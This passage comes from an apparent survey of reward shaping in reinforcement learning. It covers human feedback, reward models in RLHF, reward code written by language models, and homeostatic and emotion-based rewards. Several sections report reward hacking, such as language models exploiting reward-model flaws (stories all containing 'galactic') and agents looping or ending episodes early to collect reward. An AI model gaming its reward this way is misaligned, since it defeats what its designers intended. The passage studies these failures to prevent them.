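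4. A neural network learns from them to predict how often the user has marked similar behaviour. The program multiplies its prediction by a shaping weight and applies the result as a penalty in the next round.

The user never has to choose the size of the penalty directly. If the behaviour persists, the user marks it again and the penalty grows.

In one test, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step forward and 0 for turning, and it learned to turn on the spot forever. After an average of three feedback marks over 50 rounds, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the correct reward. Limiting a shop's deliveries took an average of 4.34 marks. Stopping a simulated car from changing lanes too often took 123.33, because the car could do so in many different ways. The shaping weight still needed tuning. On the grid, 0.1 worked best, lower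 values were too weak to correct the behaviour within 50 rounds, and 0.2 was slower, probably because it penalised good actions too.

All the users were programs that applied an exact rule. In the shop, the explanation was already a formula that a designer could have written into the reward. The tests therefore show that marks can add a known preference to the reward, but not that people can use the method to express a preference they can't define.

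### Judging an action or recommending one

A trainer can also tell the agent what to do next. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared this informative advice with evaluative advice, in which the trainer judges the agent's last action. Twenty students without machine learning experience helped an agent in Mountain Car. Ten pressed a key to recommend left or right, and ten pressed a key to agree or disagree with what the agent had just done.

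The recommendations were correct about twice as often as the judgements, and the students gave them on more than twice as many steps. Bignold and colleagues suspect that reaction time explains the difference in accuracy. In Mountain Car the right action is usually the same from one step to the next, so a recommendation that arrives a step late is still correct. A late judgement is applied to a different action, because an untrained agent changes its actions almost at random. On average, 66% of the judgements were positive, which agrees with earlier findings that trainers prefer to give praise.

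The difference in accuracy is far too large to be chance, but other results are weaker. Bignold and colleagues counted any p-value up to 0.1146 as significant, which is exactly the p-value of their finding that students thought the agent followed recommendations better. They also explained the best strategy to everyone beforehand, which gave the students the knowledge they needed to recommend actions. A person who can't drive the robot can still judge its driving if they can recognise careful driving. The paper also cites Advise as evidence for informative advice, although Advise learns from judgements of past actions.

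### Choosing how to read the feedback

A designer can repeat the virtual dog experiment with a few intended trainers, showing them the same action after poor behaviour and after good behaviour. If they rate the action differently in the two cases, the program should treat feedback as a judgement of the current policy, as COACH does. This approach also suits a trainer who has no task reward to offer and wants to correct the agent as it works.

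Treating ratings as a reward is reasonable if they don't change as the agent learns and if they measure something that matters at every level of skill, such as dirt left on the carpet. The designer still has to check for positive cycles. Approval for each step towards the goal creates them even when the trainer gives it consistently.

When there is a task reward, the designer also needs to know whether the trainer is predicting what will earn it or disagreeing with it. A trainer who knows a quicker way to the goal is predicting, so the agent should treat the feedback as advice that its own experience can overrule. Advise suits right/wrong labels whose error rate the designer can estimate, and PIES suits advice written as a formula. A trainer who wants the carpet kept clean disagrees with a reward that counts only deliveries. With Advise or PIES, the robot would eventually go back to crossing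 the carpet, so the designer should put this feedback into the reward as a permanent penalty, which ITERS can learn from the trainer's marks.

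## Shaping rewards from reward models, language models and vision models

A person can't watch a robot make a million moves, so designers often train a model to predict that person's judgements and use its output in the reward. They can also get judgements without a person, from a language model or from a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

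A *reward model* usually learns from pairs. A person sees two trips by the delivery robot and picks the better one. The model gives each trip a score r, and a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp[r(B) − r(A)])

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

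The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score fits the choices equally well. This is harmless if the robot receives one score per trip. But if the designer scores single camera images and rewards the robot after every move, the robot gets the extra 5 each time, which rewards it for staying out longer. The designer can't tell from the comparisons which constant is right.

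Training on this score alone replaces the task reward, in Bahrpeyma's sense, so the best policy under the score may not be the one people wanted.

### When the score is the whole reward

A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward model scores the finished text.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model for 200 updates on each of two tasks, writing short stories and replying to counselling patients. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories and from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay".

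The remedy adds a shaping reward to the score. Every five updates, a second language model reads 32 responses, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly, and writes at most one new penalty. A third model checks every response against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. With these penalties, the story benchmark ended at 60.5 and the counselling benchmark at 3.80, both higher than training on the score alone reached at any point. Retraining the reward model on the identified habits did not stop the exploitation.

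The penalties deliberately change which responses are best, but some are temporary. The program drops a penalty once no response triggers it, so the habit can return and last until the second model detects it again.

### Limiting what a high score can earn

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, transform the score instead. Their reward is

1/(1 + exp[r_ref − r])

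where r_ref is the score of a response that the starting model gave to the same prompt. A response level with the reference earns 0.5. A lead of 2 earns 0.88, a lead of 5 earns 0.993 and a lead of 10 earns 0.99995, so early improvements pay well and extreme scores add almost nothing.

The transformed reward still rises with the score, so the response that fools the reward model most still earns the most. The method helps only if something else holds the policy back. Usually that is a *KL penalty*, which charges the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

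(starting probability) × exp(reward/β)

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The last three columns show how often the trained model would give each one.

| Response | Starting probability | Lead over reference | Raw score, β = 1 | Raw score, β = 3 | Transformed, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0 | 3.8% | 80.1% | 16.2% |
| Good | 10% | 2 | 3.1% | 17.4% | 81.1% |
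| Fools the reward model | 0.1% | 10 | 93.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

With raw scores, a KL penalty strong enough to suppress the bad response also stops the model from learning the good one. The transformed reward avoids this problem because the bad response earns only slightly more than the good one, and the model rarely gave the bad response to begin with.

Fu and colleagues compared methods after one pass through the training data, using another language model as the judge and correcting for response length. The judge preferred the trained model to the starting model 0.1% of the time after training on raw scores, and 70.8% of the time with the transformed reward. Rescaling scores between the lowest and highest seen so far gave 67.0%. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average gave 0%, probably because those limits rise with the average. The transformation did little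 to improve the best version of the model reached during training. It mainly gives the designer more time to stop training before quality collapses. One of the four base models never collapsed even without it.

The KL penalty can also preserve habits that the designer wants to remove. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these responses at 1 and 2. With a KL penalty weight of β = 1, using those values as rewards raises the neutral response's share only to 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. A designer who sets rewards equal to the user's true values may therefore get the preferred response much less often than intended.

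Wang and colleagues proved that when rewards must stay between 0 and a cap B, the best reward gives B to every response the user values above some threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up receiving, 1.69 in the example. The proof assumes the designer knows the user's values. If a reward model rates a bad response above the threshold, that response also earns B, but no more than a good one does.

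### Spreading one score over many tokens

A single score at the end of a long response doesn't show which words were responsible for it. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score among the tokens, using attention weights that the reward model calculates while scoring the response. These weights indicate how heavily the model draws on each token. If a three-token response scores 2 and the weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the tokens receive 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6. The designer can distribute the whole score this way or keep part of it for the end.

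Chan and colleagues present this as potential-based shaping without discounting. The potential of a partial response is the final score multiplied by the sum of the weights so far. This potential is odd because it depends on text that the model hasn't written yet and isn't zero at the end. More simply, every finished response earns the same total as before, so no policy's return changes. With discounting, the totals would differ because the early tokens' shares would count for more.

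The table gives the average reward during training, as scored by each task's reward model.

| Task | One score at the end | Even split over tokens | Split by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, splitting the score according to attention matched the best result of ordinary training in fewer than half as many steps. In dialogue, an even split achieved most of the gain, so the timing of the reward mattered more than which tokens received it. An automatic judge preferred the dialogue model trained with attention weights to the ordinary one 69.3% of the time. Chan and colleagues warn that a method that raises the score faster might also exploit the reward model faster, although they saw no sign of this. *SCAR* (2025) criticises attention as a rough guide to credit and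 instead divides the score among pieces of text according to their marginal contributions.

A shaping reward can be called potential-based and still give the agent a lasting preference. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) derives a shaping reward from a model that scores reasoning and sets the question's potential to zero, so the shaping rewards over a response sum to the reasoning score of the finished answer. The policy invariance theorem requires the potential at the end of the response to be zero, a condition that *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) repeats for language-model agents. Without it, the better reasoned of two equally correct answers can earn more reward. A designer may well want that preference, but the shaping is then not policy-invariant.

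### Reward code written by language models

Language models can also write the shaping reward as a program. Among earlier systems, Eureka searches through hundreds of candidate programs, and Text2Reward writes one from a description of the task. The May 2026 study *When LLM Reward Design Fails* examined why such programs go wrong. A language model wrote a reward function, an agent trained with it for 500 episodes, and the language model then received the results with warnings about likely faults. It could revise the function in up to three such rounds before the full training of 3,000 episodes. The table gives average success rates over ten runs in four of the study's grid worlds.

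| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In DoorKey, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, success depended almost entirely on which reward function the language model wrote. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, walking forward indefinitely would earn up to 2, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. Other functions contained errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions.

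Revision probably helped less than the table suggests, because the language model revised with a list of common faults that it didn't have for its first attempt. When it had that list and a full description of the environment from the start, revision brought no statistically significant gain in any of six comparisons. The clearest improvement was from 84.2% to 99.9%, for Claude Opus 5 on KeyCorridor. Designers should therefore include the list in the first request.

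Automatic warnings can also make a reward worse. Two simulated running and hopping tasks had no measure of success, so the program recorded zero success alongside a high reward and reported cheating in every round. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

None of these functions had to be potential-based. A designer could instead ask the language model for a function Φ that scores states, and have fixed code calculate the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The language model then couldn't write a bonus for every step forward.

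### A potential learned from image comparisons

In the June 2026 study *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko learned the potential from images. Given a goal such as "Open a drawer" and two images of a robot arm, a small vision-language model chose the image closer to the goal. It labelled 20 pairs every 4,000 steps. Müller and Kudenko trained a reward model on these labels and used its output, mapped to between 0 and 0.9, as the potential, which they set to zero at terminal states.

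On seven tasks with five runs each, the potential sped up learning compared with the goal reward alone, though only slightly for opening a door and a drawer. Adding the output of the same kind of model directly to the goal reward helped with opening a window and a microwave but interfered with learning to press a button, turn on a burner and flip a light switch.

The vision-language model's labels were poor. Their accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 75.3% across tasks, while always choosing the same side would have scored 49.5%. On four tasks, the model picked the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of what the images showed.

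To measure how much accuracy matters, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program whose error rate they could set, and ran 20 agents per setting on the door task. The agents learned faster than unshaped ones only when at least about 60% of the labels were right. When most labels were wrong, they learned more slowly at first. Even when every label was wrong, they learned to open the door, as the theorem predicts for an agent that explores enough.

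Those agents also ended up ahead of the unshaped ones, which is harder to explain. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misleading rewards may improve exploration. But according to the listed settings, the shaped agents learned from a store of 200,000 past moves and the unshaped agents from a store of 1,000,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

### A potential from a language model's progress scores

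In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (August 2026), Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba use a language model to divide the task into subgoals and to rate, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential is this rating multiplied by a constant c. They argue that the ratings can be wrong in any state without changing the best policy, and they checked this with four different potentials on a three-state process.

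The best policy stayed the same in all four cases, but the check didn't follow the theorem exactly. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the reported best return fell from 0.90 to 0.71. With a final potential of zero, it would have fallen to −0.10. In the same process, a final potential of −2 with zero elsewhere would make finishing worth −0.72 and looping worth −0.47, so the best policy would change.

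A second problem arises when the subgoal changes. The published formula is

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

where g is the subgoal at the start of the move. Suppose the language model sends the delivery robot first to the doorway on the long route, and c is 1. On arrival, the rating for "reach the doorway" is 1 and the rating for the next subgoal is 0.2. The arrival earns 0.9 × 1, but the next move subtracts 0.2 instead of 1. The robot keeps the difference, worth 0.72 at the start of the trip. If the short route completes no subgoal, this is enough to make the long route better, so a bad plan can change the best policy after all. Using the new subgoal's rating for the arrival state would restore the cancellation.

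Hounwanou and colleagues ran their experiment with c = 0 because rating every step on their hardware would have taken weeks. The experiment therefore tested only the subgoals, not whether this kind of shaping helps. In a small DoorKey grid, with three runs per method, ordinary PPO succeeded in 28.1% of episodes and the version with subgoals in 9.3%, with widely overlapping intervals. The agent with subgoals never advanced past its first one, because the language model wrote instructions such as "Move down to reach the wall" and the completion checker recognised only phrases such as "unlock the door".

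### Whether to use the model for the potential or the reward

If a trained model supplies only the potential, its errors can slow learning but can't change which policy is best, as long as the formula and the final potential are right. The door experiment supports this. But the model's good judgements cancel out along with its errors, so a dislike of carpet won't last, however accurate the labels are.

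To make the preference last, the designer has to put the model's judgement into the reward, where its errors matter. Suppose an image model checks for carpet after every move, and each detection subtracts 0.2 from the robot's reward. If the model detects carpet 90% of the time and its errors are random, the long route remains better if false alarms occur on fewer than about 27% of bare cells. Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the model always classifies the second and third cells of the long route as carpet, both routes receive the same penalty and the robot takes the short one.

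Training tends to exploit a model's consistent errors, as it did with the "galactic" stories. A narrow question such as "is this carpet?" gives the robot fewer errors to exploit than "is this a good delivery?", and the designer can check the answers against a floor plan. A second model can still judge progress towards the goal if its output is used only as a potential.

This division of labour requires a task reward that the designer trusts. For stories and counselling replies, the reward model's score is often the only reward available. If the designer used that score only as a potential, set to zero at the end of each episode, every policy would have the same return, so training would not favour better writing.

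## Rewards from simulated bodily needs

A delivery robot needs a charge more when its battery is almost empty than when it is nearly full, but a fixed bonus for charging is the same in both cases. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, the reward depends on how much the agent needs what it gets. Keramati and Gutkin proposed this in 2011, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, to explain how animals learn to keep quantities such as body temperature stable. It is also another way for designers to give an agent a lasting preference.

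### Drives and set points

The agent has one or more internal variables, such as stored energy, and each has an ideal value called its *set point*. The *drive* D measures how far the variables are from their set points. The reward is the fall in drive:

r = D_t − D_{t+1}

An action that moves the agent away from its set points raises the drive and produces a negative reward. The idea goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, who argued in 1943 that food is rewarding because it reduces a need.

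Suppose the robot's energy runs from 0 to 1, its set point is 1, and its drive is D = (1 − energy)². Charging from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the drive from 0.64 to 0.36 and earns a reward of 0.28. Charging from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers it from 0.09 to 0.01 and earns 0.08, so the same charge earns 3.5 times as much when the robot is depleted. This drive also makes the robot prefer a reliable charger to an unreliable one that adds the same amount on average. At 0.2, the robot earns 0.28 from a charger that always adds 0.2, but an average of 0.24 from one that adds 0.4 half the time and nothing otherwise.

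With several variables hᵢ and set points pᵢ, the drive is

D = (Σ|pᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

If n is 4 and m is 2, a robot with only one unmet need has the squared drive above. A second unmet need reduces the reward for meeting the first. If the robot is also overheated, with a deviation of 0.8, charging from 0.2 to 0.4 gives a reward of 0.17 instead of 0.28. Keramati and Gutkin chose a formula with this property because thirst suppresses food-seeking in animals. Their 2014 paper, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gives the condition n > m > 1 for these effects. The 2011 paper has m greater than n, which would make charging less rewarding the more depleted the robot is.

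Designers express their preferences by choosing the variables, their set points and the weight on each deviation. The variables don't have to be bodily. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) mentions a proposal that people's financial goals act as set points. Designers can also use the same variables to build emotion signals, such as a simulated fear of an empty battery.

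Their review finds ample evidence that an animal's needs affect its brain's reward signals. Nerve pathways that track the body's state reach the dopamine system, which signals rewards and predictions of reward. For example, Grove and colleagues (2022) found a pathway that carries information about fluid balance to the dopamine system, and showed that mice can learn to prefer drinks that rehydrate them. Liu and colleagues (2025) found a circuit that may regulate social contact in a similar way. These findings support the general idea, but they don't establish this formula for the drive.

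### Why the preference lasts

The homeostatic reward is potential-based shaping with Φ = −D but without the γ, an omission that also gave the robot a lasting preference in the carpet example. At every step the agent earns (1 − γ)D_{t+1} less than under the exact form, D_t − γD_{t+1}. In a task that never ends, its discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗD_{t+1}

The exact form would leave only D₀ of the return. The factors (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so the agent's return is its present drive minus a weighted average of its future drive. The agent can raise its return only by keeping its future drive low.

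Keramati and Gutkin proved in 2014 that maximising this reward minimises discounted future drive, for paths that end at the set point. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) derives the same result for continuous time. Both proofs need discounting, because with γ = 1 only the first and last drives count, so an agent could go hungry all day and make up for it with one meal at the end. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues compared several earlier definitions of homeostatic reward in experiments with continuous motor control and found that the difference in drives worked best (*Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, 2021).

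A designer could use this to protect the carpet. Suppose the robot works without a break and has an internal count of recent carpet crossings, with a set point of 0 and a drive equal to the count squared. The first crossing brings a penalty of 1, and a second crossing before the count has fallen brings a penalty of 3. The robot gets the penalty back when the count falls, but discounted for the delay. With γ = 0.9, the net penalty for a single crossing is 0.1 if the count recovers after one move and 0.65 if it recovers after ten. The designer can therefore make the robot avoid the carpet more strongly by lengthening the recovery time. The squared drive also discourages frequent crossings more than occasional ones.

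An agent that minimises future drive can also learn to act before a need arises. In Keramati and Gutkin's example, a cue warns an animal that it is about to get cold. If the cold lowers its temperature by 2 degrees and the animal does nothing, the squared deviations from its ideal temperature are 0 and then 4. If it first warms itself by 1 degree, they are 1 and then 1, which is better when γ is close to 1. Rats did something similar in an earlier experiment. A cue preceded daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and the drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal.

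If an episode ends with a drive of D_T, the total reward is the same as if the drive had stayed at D_T forever. A fully charged robot that ends the episode by rolling down a nearby staircase therefore loses almost no reward, and it avoids the drive it would build up by working. The designer can prevent this by setting the energy to 0 when the robot has an accident, which raises the drive to 1.

### When the robot stops working

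If a delivery robot is rewarded only for keeping its battery charged, its best policy once the battery is full is to stay at the charger, because every move away raises the drive. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this kind of stopping in a simulation of thirsty animals that pecked a key for water. The simulated agent pecked more as it learned what the key did, then stopped as it approached its set point. Stopping is appropriate for an animal that has drunk enough, but a delivery robot should keep working after its battery is full.

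The designer can multiply the homeostatic reward by a shaping weight w and add it to the task reward. Suppose the robot starts with a full battery and each move uses 0.1 of its energy. The short route has a task return of 0.729 and a homeostatic return of −0.129. The robot delivers the parcel if w is below about 5.7 and stays on the charger if w is higher.

The battery also penalizes detours. The long route's homeostatic return is −0.253, so with w = 1 the carpet penalty per cell must exceed 0.154 to keep the robot off the carpet, compared with 0.081 without the battery. A designer who adds a need should therefore recalculate the penalties already in the reward.

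*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) also uses a weight to balance internal regulation against the task. It suggests that task success may then not make up for severe internal instability, whereas it can in simple reward shaping. But if the program simply adds the two rewards, a large enough task reward will outweigh the internal one at any finite weight. A robot whose battery must never run out needs a hard limit, such as a rule that sends it to the charger at 10% charge.

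The designer could also make the task a need by adding a variable for the number of undelivered parcels, with a set point of 0. The variable rises with each new order and falls with each delivery, so the robot can rest only when its battery is full and no parcels are waiting.

### Conflicting needs

An agent with several needs often can't meet them all at once. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) put four resources in different parts of a grid. The agent's internal level of each resource fell steadily, so if it stayed near one, it ran short of the other three. They compared a single neural network, trained on the combined drive, with four smaller networks that each learned to meet one need. To choose an action, the program added up the four networks' Q-values.

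The single network did better when it acted at random for longer at the start, while the four networks needed almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one need determined the action, the networks for the other needs learned about places they would not have led the agent to. The four networks also reached stable levels sooner.

Halfway through another test, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the four levels at 20, although its set point was 5. The single network then failed to keep the other three levels stable, while the four separate networks succeeded. The researchers present this as an advantage of separate learners, but the reward formula may explain much of the difference. They used n = 4 and m = 2 for the combined drive. With these values, correcting a deviation of 1 earns 1 when all the other levels are at their set points. When the fourth level is stuck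 15 away from its set point, the same correction earns about 0.002. The separate networks' rewards for correcting the other three levels didn't shrink, so the experiment can't show how much the separation helped.

A faulty temperature sensor could make a robot nearly indifferent to an empty battery. Adding up squared deviations without taking a root prevents this, because the reward for meeting one need then doesn't depend on the others.

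The designer can also decide in advance which need should take priority. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal that needed two nutrients, "red" and "blue". The reward was the fall in drive, minus small penalties for poor posture and motor use. They varied the weight on blue relative to red from 1:1 to 16:1. With equal weights, the animal balanced the two nutrients. As the weight on blue rose, it let its red level drift further from the set point, until it almost ignored red.

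The weights had these effects without any change to the animal's body or training method, which makes them a practical way to express a preference. But the averages included only animals that survived the test, and Yoshida and colleagues left out food mixtures on which the animal survived in ten or fewer of the 20 runs. The results therefore provide little evidence about how dangerous uneven weights are.

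A change in the food also caused mistakes. During training, blue food contained only the blue nutrient. In one test, all the food, including the blue, contained the same mixture, which was mostly the red nutrient. Animals with equal weights took in far too much red, though their needs had not changed, probably because they still collected blue food whenever they were short of blue, as they had learned to do in training.

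### Badly chosen set points

A drive that counts deviations in both directions can make an agent waste resources. Suppose the designer gives the robot's battery a set point of 0.8. If the battery is full, running it down to 0.9 reduces the squared deviation from 0.04 to 0.01 and earns a reward of 0.03. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) distinguishes this kind of drive from one that counts only deficits, since an animal that has eaten enough doesn't try to become hungry again. For the battery, the designer can use max(0, 0.8 − energy)², which is zero whenever the energy is above 0.8, but temperature needs a drive that counts deviations in both directions.

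A bonus for meeting a need can accidentally move the set point. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a constant T to the reward for very tasty food, and their simulated agents ate more and settled above the original set point. With a squared drive and portions of size K, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). If the robot charges in steps of 0.1, a bonus of 0.02 per step moves its set point from 0.8 to 0.9.

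Errors in measuring the benefit can be worse. Food injected into a vein often doesn't reward an animal, even though it reduces the need. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that animals estimate the benefit of food from its taste and smell, which would also explain the appeal of saccharin, a sweetener without calories. A robot rewarded on docking for the charge it expects could dock with a broken charger again and again, earning the same reward each time because its battery stays empty. The designer can avoid this positive cycle by basing the reward on the battery level measured after charging.

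Set points can also change. Yoshida and colleagues' review describes a model of cocaine addiction that extends the theory to include such changes, and another model that treats some symptoms of depression as a distorted drive. If a robot's set point changes with experience, the designer should check it during use as well as at the start.

### Giving an agent its partner's needs

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether one simulated agent would look after another. Only the first agent, the Possessor, had access to food. At each step, it could eat or pass food to the second agent, the Partner. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10% chance of becoming low at each step unless that agent received food. The episode ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row.

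They compared four conditions, with 20 runs each:

- The Possessor had only its own need.
- It could also see the Partner's energy.
- It couldn't see the Partner's energy, but its drive included half of the Partner's drive.
- It could see the Partner's energy, and its drive included half of the Partner's drive.

Helping appeared only in the two conditions with a coupled drive. In these conditions, a Possessor that couldn't see its Partner's energy passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it. A Possessor that could see its Partner's energy passed food more selectively, when that energy was low. The same two conditions produced helping in a small grid, where the Possessor had to carry food to the Partner, and in an open field, where both agents could move and an injured agent depended on the other for food.

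The result follows from the drive formula. Low energy adds 2.94 to an agent's drive. If the Partner is low, passing food reduces a coupled Possessor's drive by half of that, or 1.47. Missing a meal gives a Possessor with high energy a 10% chance of becoming low, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. Without coupling, the Possessor takes that risk and gains nothing. Yoshida and Man show that always eating is then the best policy, so seeing the Partner's hunger couldn't make helping worthwhile. The Partner's death ended the episode, but this gave a well-fed Possessor no reason to help, because its own drive was low at the end.

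In a further test, the Possessor couldn't read the Partner's energy directly. Each agent displayed a simulated facial expression, made up of five numbers that depended on its energy. The Possessor trained a decoder on its own expressions and energy, then used it to estimate the Partner's energy from the Partner's expressions. The table shows how many steps the pair survived in the grid, with 95% intervals.

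| Partner's need in the drive? | What the Possessor sees | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| No | Decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Yes | Neither | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Yes | Expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Yes | Decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Coupling mattered much more than accurate decoding. Even an untrained decoder improved survival, which Yoshida and Man did not expect. This may be because its output still changed with the Partner's energy. The method assumes that both agents express the same need in the same way. A robot that decoded a person's face using its own expressions could easily misread the person's needs.

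*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026) distinguishes coupling from adding a separate reward for the partner's welfare. In Yoshida and Man's formula, the two are equivalent because the formula adds the drives together. They differ if the program combines the deficits before squaring them, as in (own deficit + half the partner's deficit)². With this drive, reducing the agent's own deficit from 0.6 to 0.4 earns 0.20 if the partner has no deficit, but 0.36 if the partner's deficit is 0.8. The partner's distress then makes the agent's own food more rewarding too, which could lead the agent to eat when it should help.

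An agent's own hunger can also weaken its incentive to help. The review by Yoshida and colleagues cites evidence from Pozo and colleagues (2023) that an energy deficit hinders helping in animals. Similarly, in Keramati and Gutkin's drive, one unmet need lowers the reward for meeting another when m is above 1. To keep a robot helping when its own battery is low, a designer can add the partner's drive to the robot's own, as Yoshida and Man did, and give the partner's a large enough weight.

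## Rewards from simulated emotion and curiosity

A designer can also compute a reward from a signal modelled on an emotion, such as fear or surprise. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) reviews 52 papers on agents with signals of this kind. It discusses separately where each signal comes from and what it does to the agent.

### Where a signal comes from and what it does

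Some signals come from simulated needs. In one early robot, collisions produced fear and lack of progress produced anger. Other signals come from *appraisal*, a term from psychology for judging whether an event is new, controllable or relevant to one's goals. A third group comes from the agent's value estimates. Joy, for example, can be the amount by which a move turned out better than expected, which is the error that Q-learning corrects. Fear of a place can be the lowest Q-value the agent has recorded there.

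Labels for simulated emotions don't have agreed formulas. Moerland and colleagues found that "control" was high in one paper when the agent had often visited a state, in another when there were no obstacles, and in a third when the agent had mostly succeeded. A designer who copies an emotion from a paper should copy the formula and not rely on the name.

Suppose a delivery robot's fear rises near a staircase. The designer can use this signal in several ways:

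- Subtract it from the reward, which is reward shaping and can give the robot a lasting preference for staying away from stairs.
- Add it to the state, so that the robot can learn one way of driving when fear is high and another when it is low.
- Let it change a learning setting, such as the learning rate.
- Let it change how randomly the robot chooses its actions.
- Display it to people nearby without letting it affect the robot.

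If the signal changes only the learning rate or the randomness during training, the best policy for the task stays the same. But one of the reviewed systems lowered the discount factor when fear was high, which may change the best policy because the robot gives less weight to future rewards.

### A reward built from appraisals

An appraisal-based shaping reward is usually a weighted sum. With novelty, control and goal relevance, it can take the form

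F = w₁/(1 + n) + w₂n/(1 + n) + w₃/(1 + d)

In this formula, n is the number of earlier visits to the state and d is the number of moves from there to the goal. The first term rewards novelty, and the second rewards control, meaning familiarity. The third measures relevance, and Moerland and colleagues take it from Sequeira and colleagues (2011).

Suppose the robot has entered the first cell of the short route nine times and has never tried the long route. The second-to-last column uses weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and the last column swaps the weights on novelty and control.

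| Route | Novelty | Control | Relevance | F, more weight on novelty | F, more weight on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.185 | 0.265 |
| Long | 1 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.150 |

The designer expresses a preference through the weights, which can reward the robot either for trying the unfamiliar route or for keeping to the familiar one. Either preference lasts only until the robot has visited both cells equally often. Their novelty and control terms are then the same, and the cells differ only in relevance.

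Relevance doesn't fade, and a weight of 0.3 is already too high. If the robot stands one move from the goal forever, it earns 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 per step, or 1.5 in total. Finishing earns only 1.3 (1 from the task and 0.3 for relevance), so the best policy is never to deliver the parcel. The same problem arises for any weight above 0.25. If relevance is only meant to guide learning, using it as a potential avoids this problem.

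Moerland and colleagues point out that in two of the main early experiments with appraisals, the emotional agents received an estimate of the distance to the goal, which the ordinary agents they were compared with did not have. Better results could therefore have come from that estimate rather than from the simulated emotion.

Sequeira and colleagues also searched for weights that helped the agent achieve its goal, and in 2014 they used genetic programming to evolve the signals themselves. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evolved signals improved performance on several tasks and resembled appraisals such as novelty. In this approach, the designer expresses a preference through the measure of success that the search uses.

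### Early experiments with emotions and human arousal

*Q-Learning with Basic Emotions* (Badoy and Teknomo, 2016) used emotions to control an agent's movement on a 15 × 15 grid. The program derived joy, sadness, fear and anger by comparing path lengths with the agent's earlier record. Joy made the agent move in a random direction, while the other three made it take the best action it knew. A joyful or angry agent moved one or two cells per step, and a sad or frightened one moved one cell or none.

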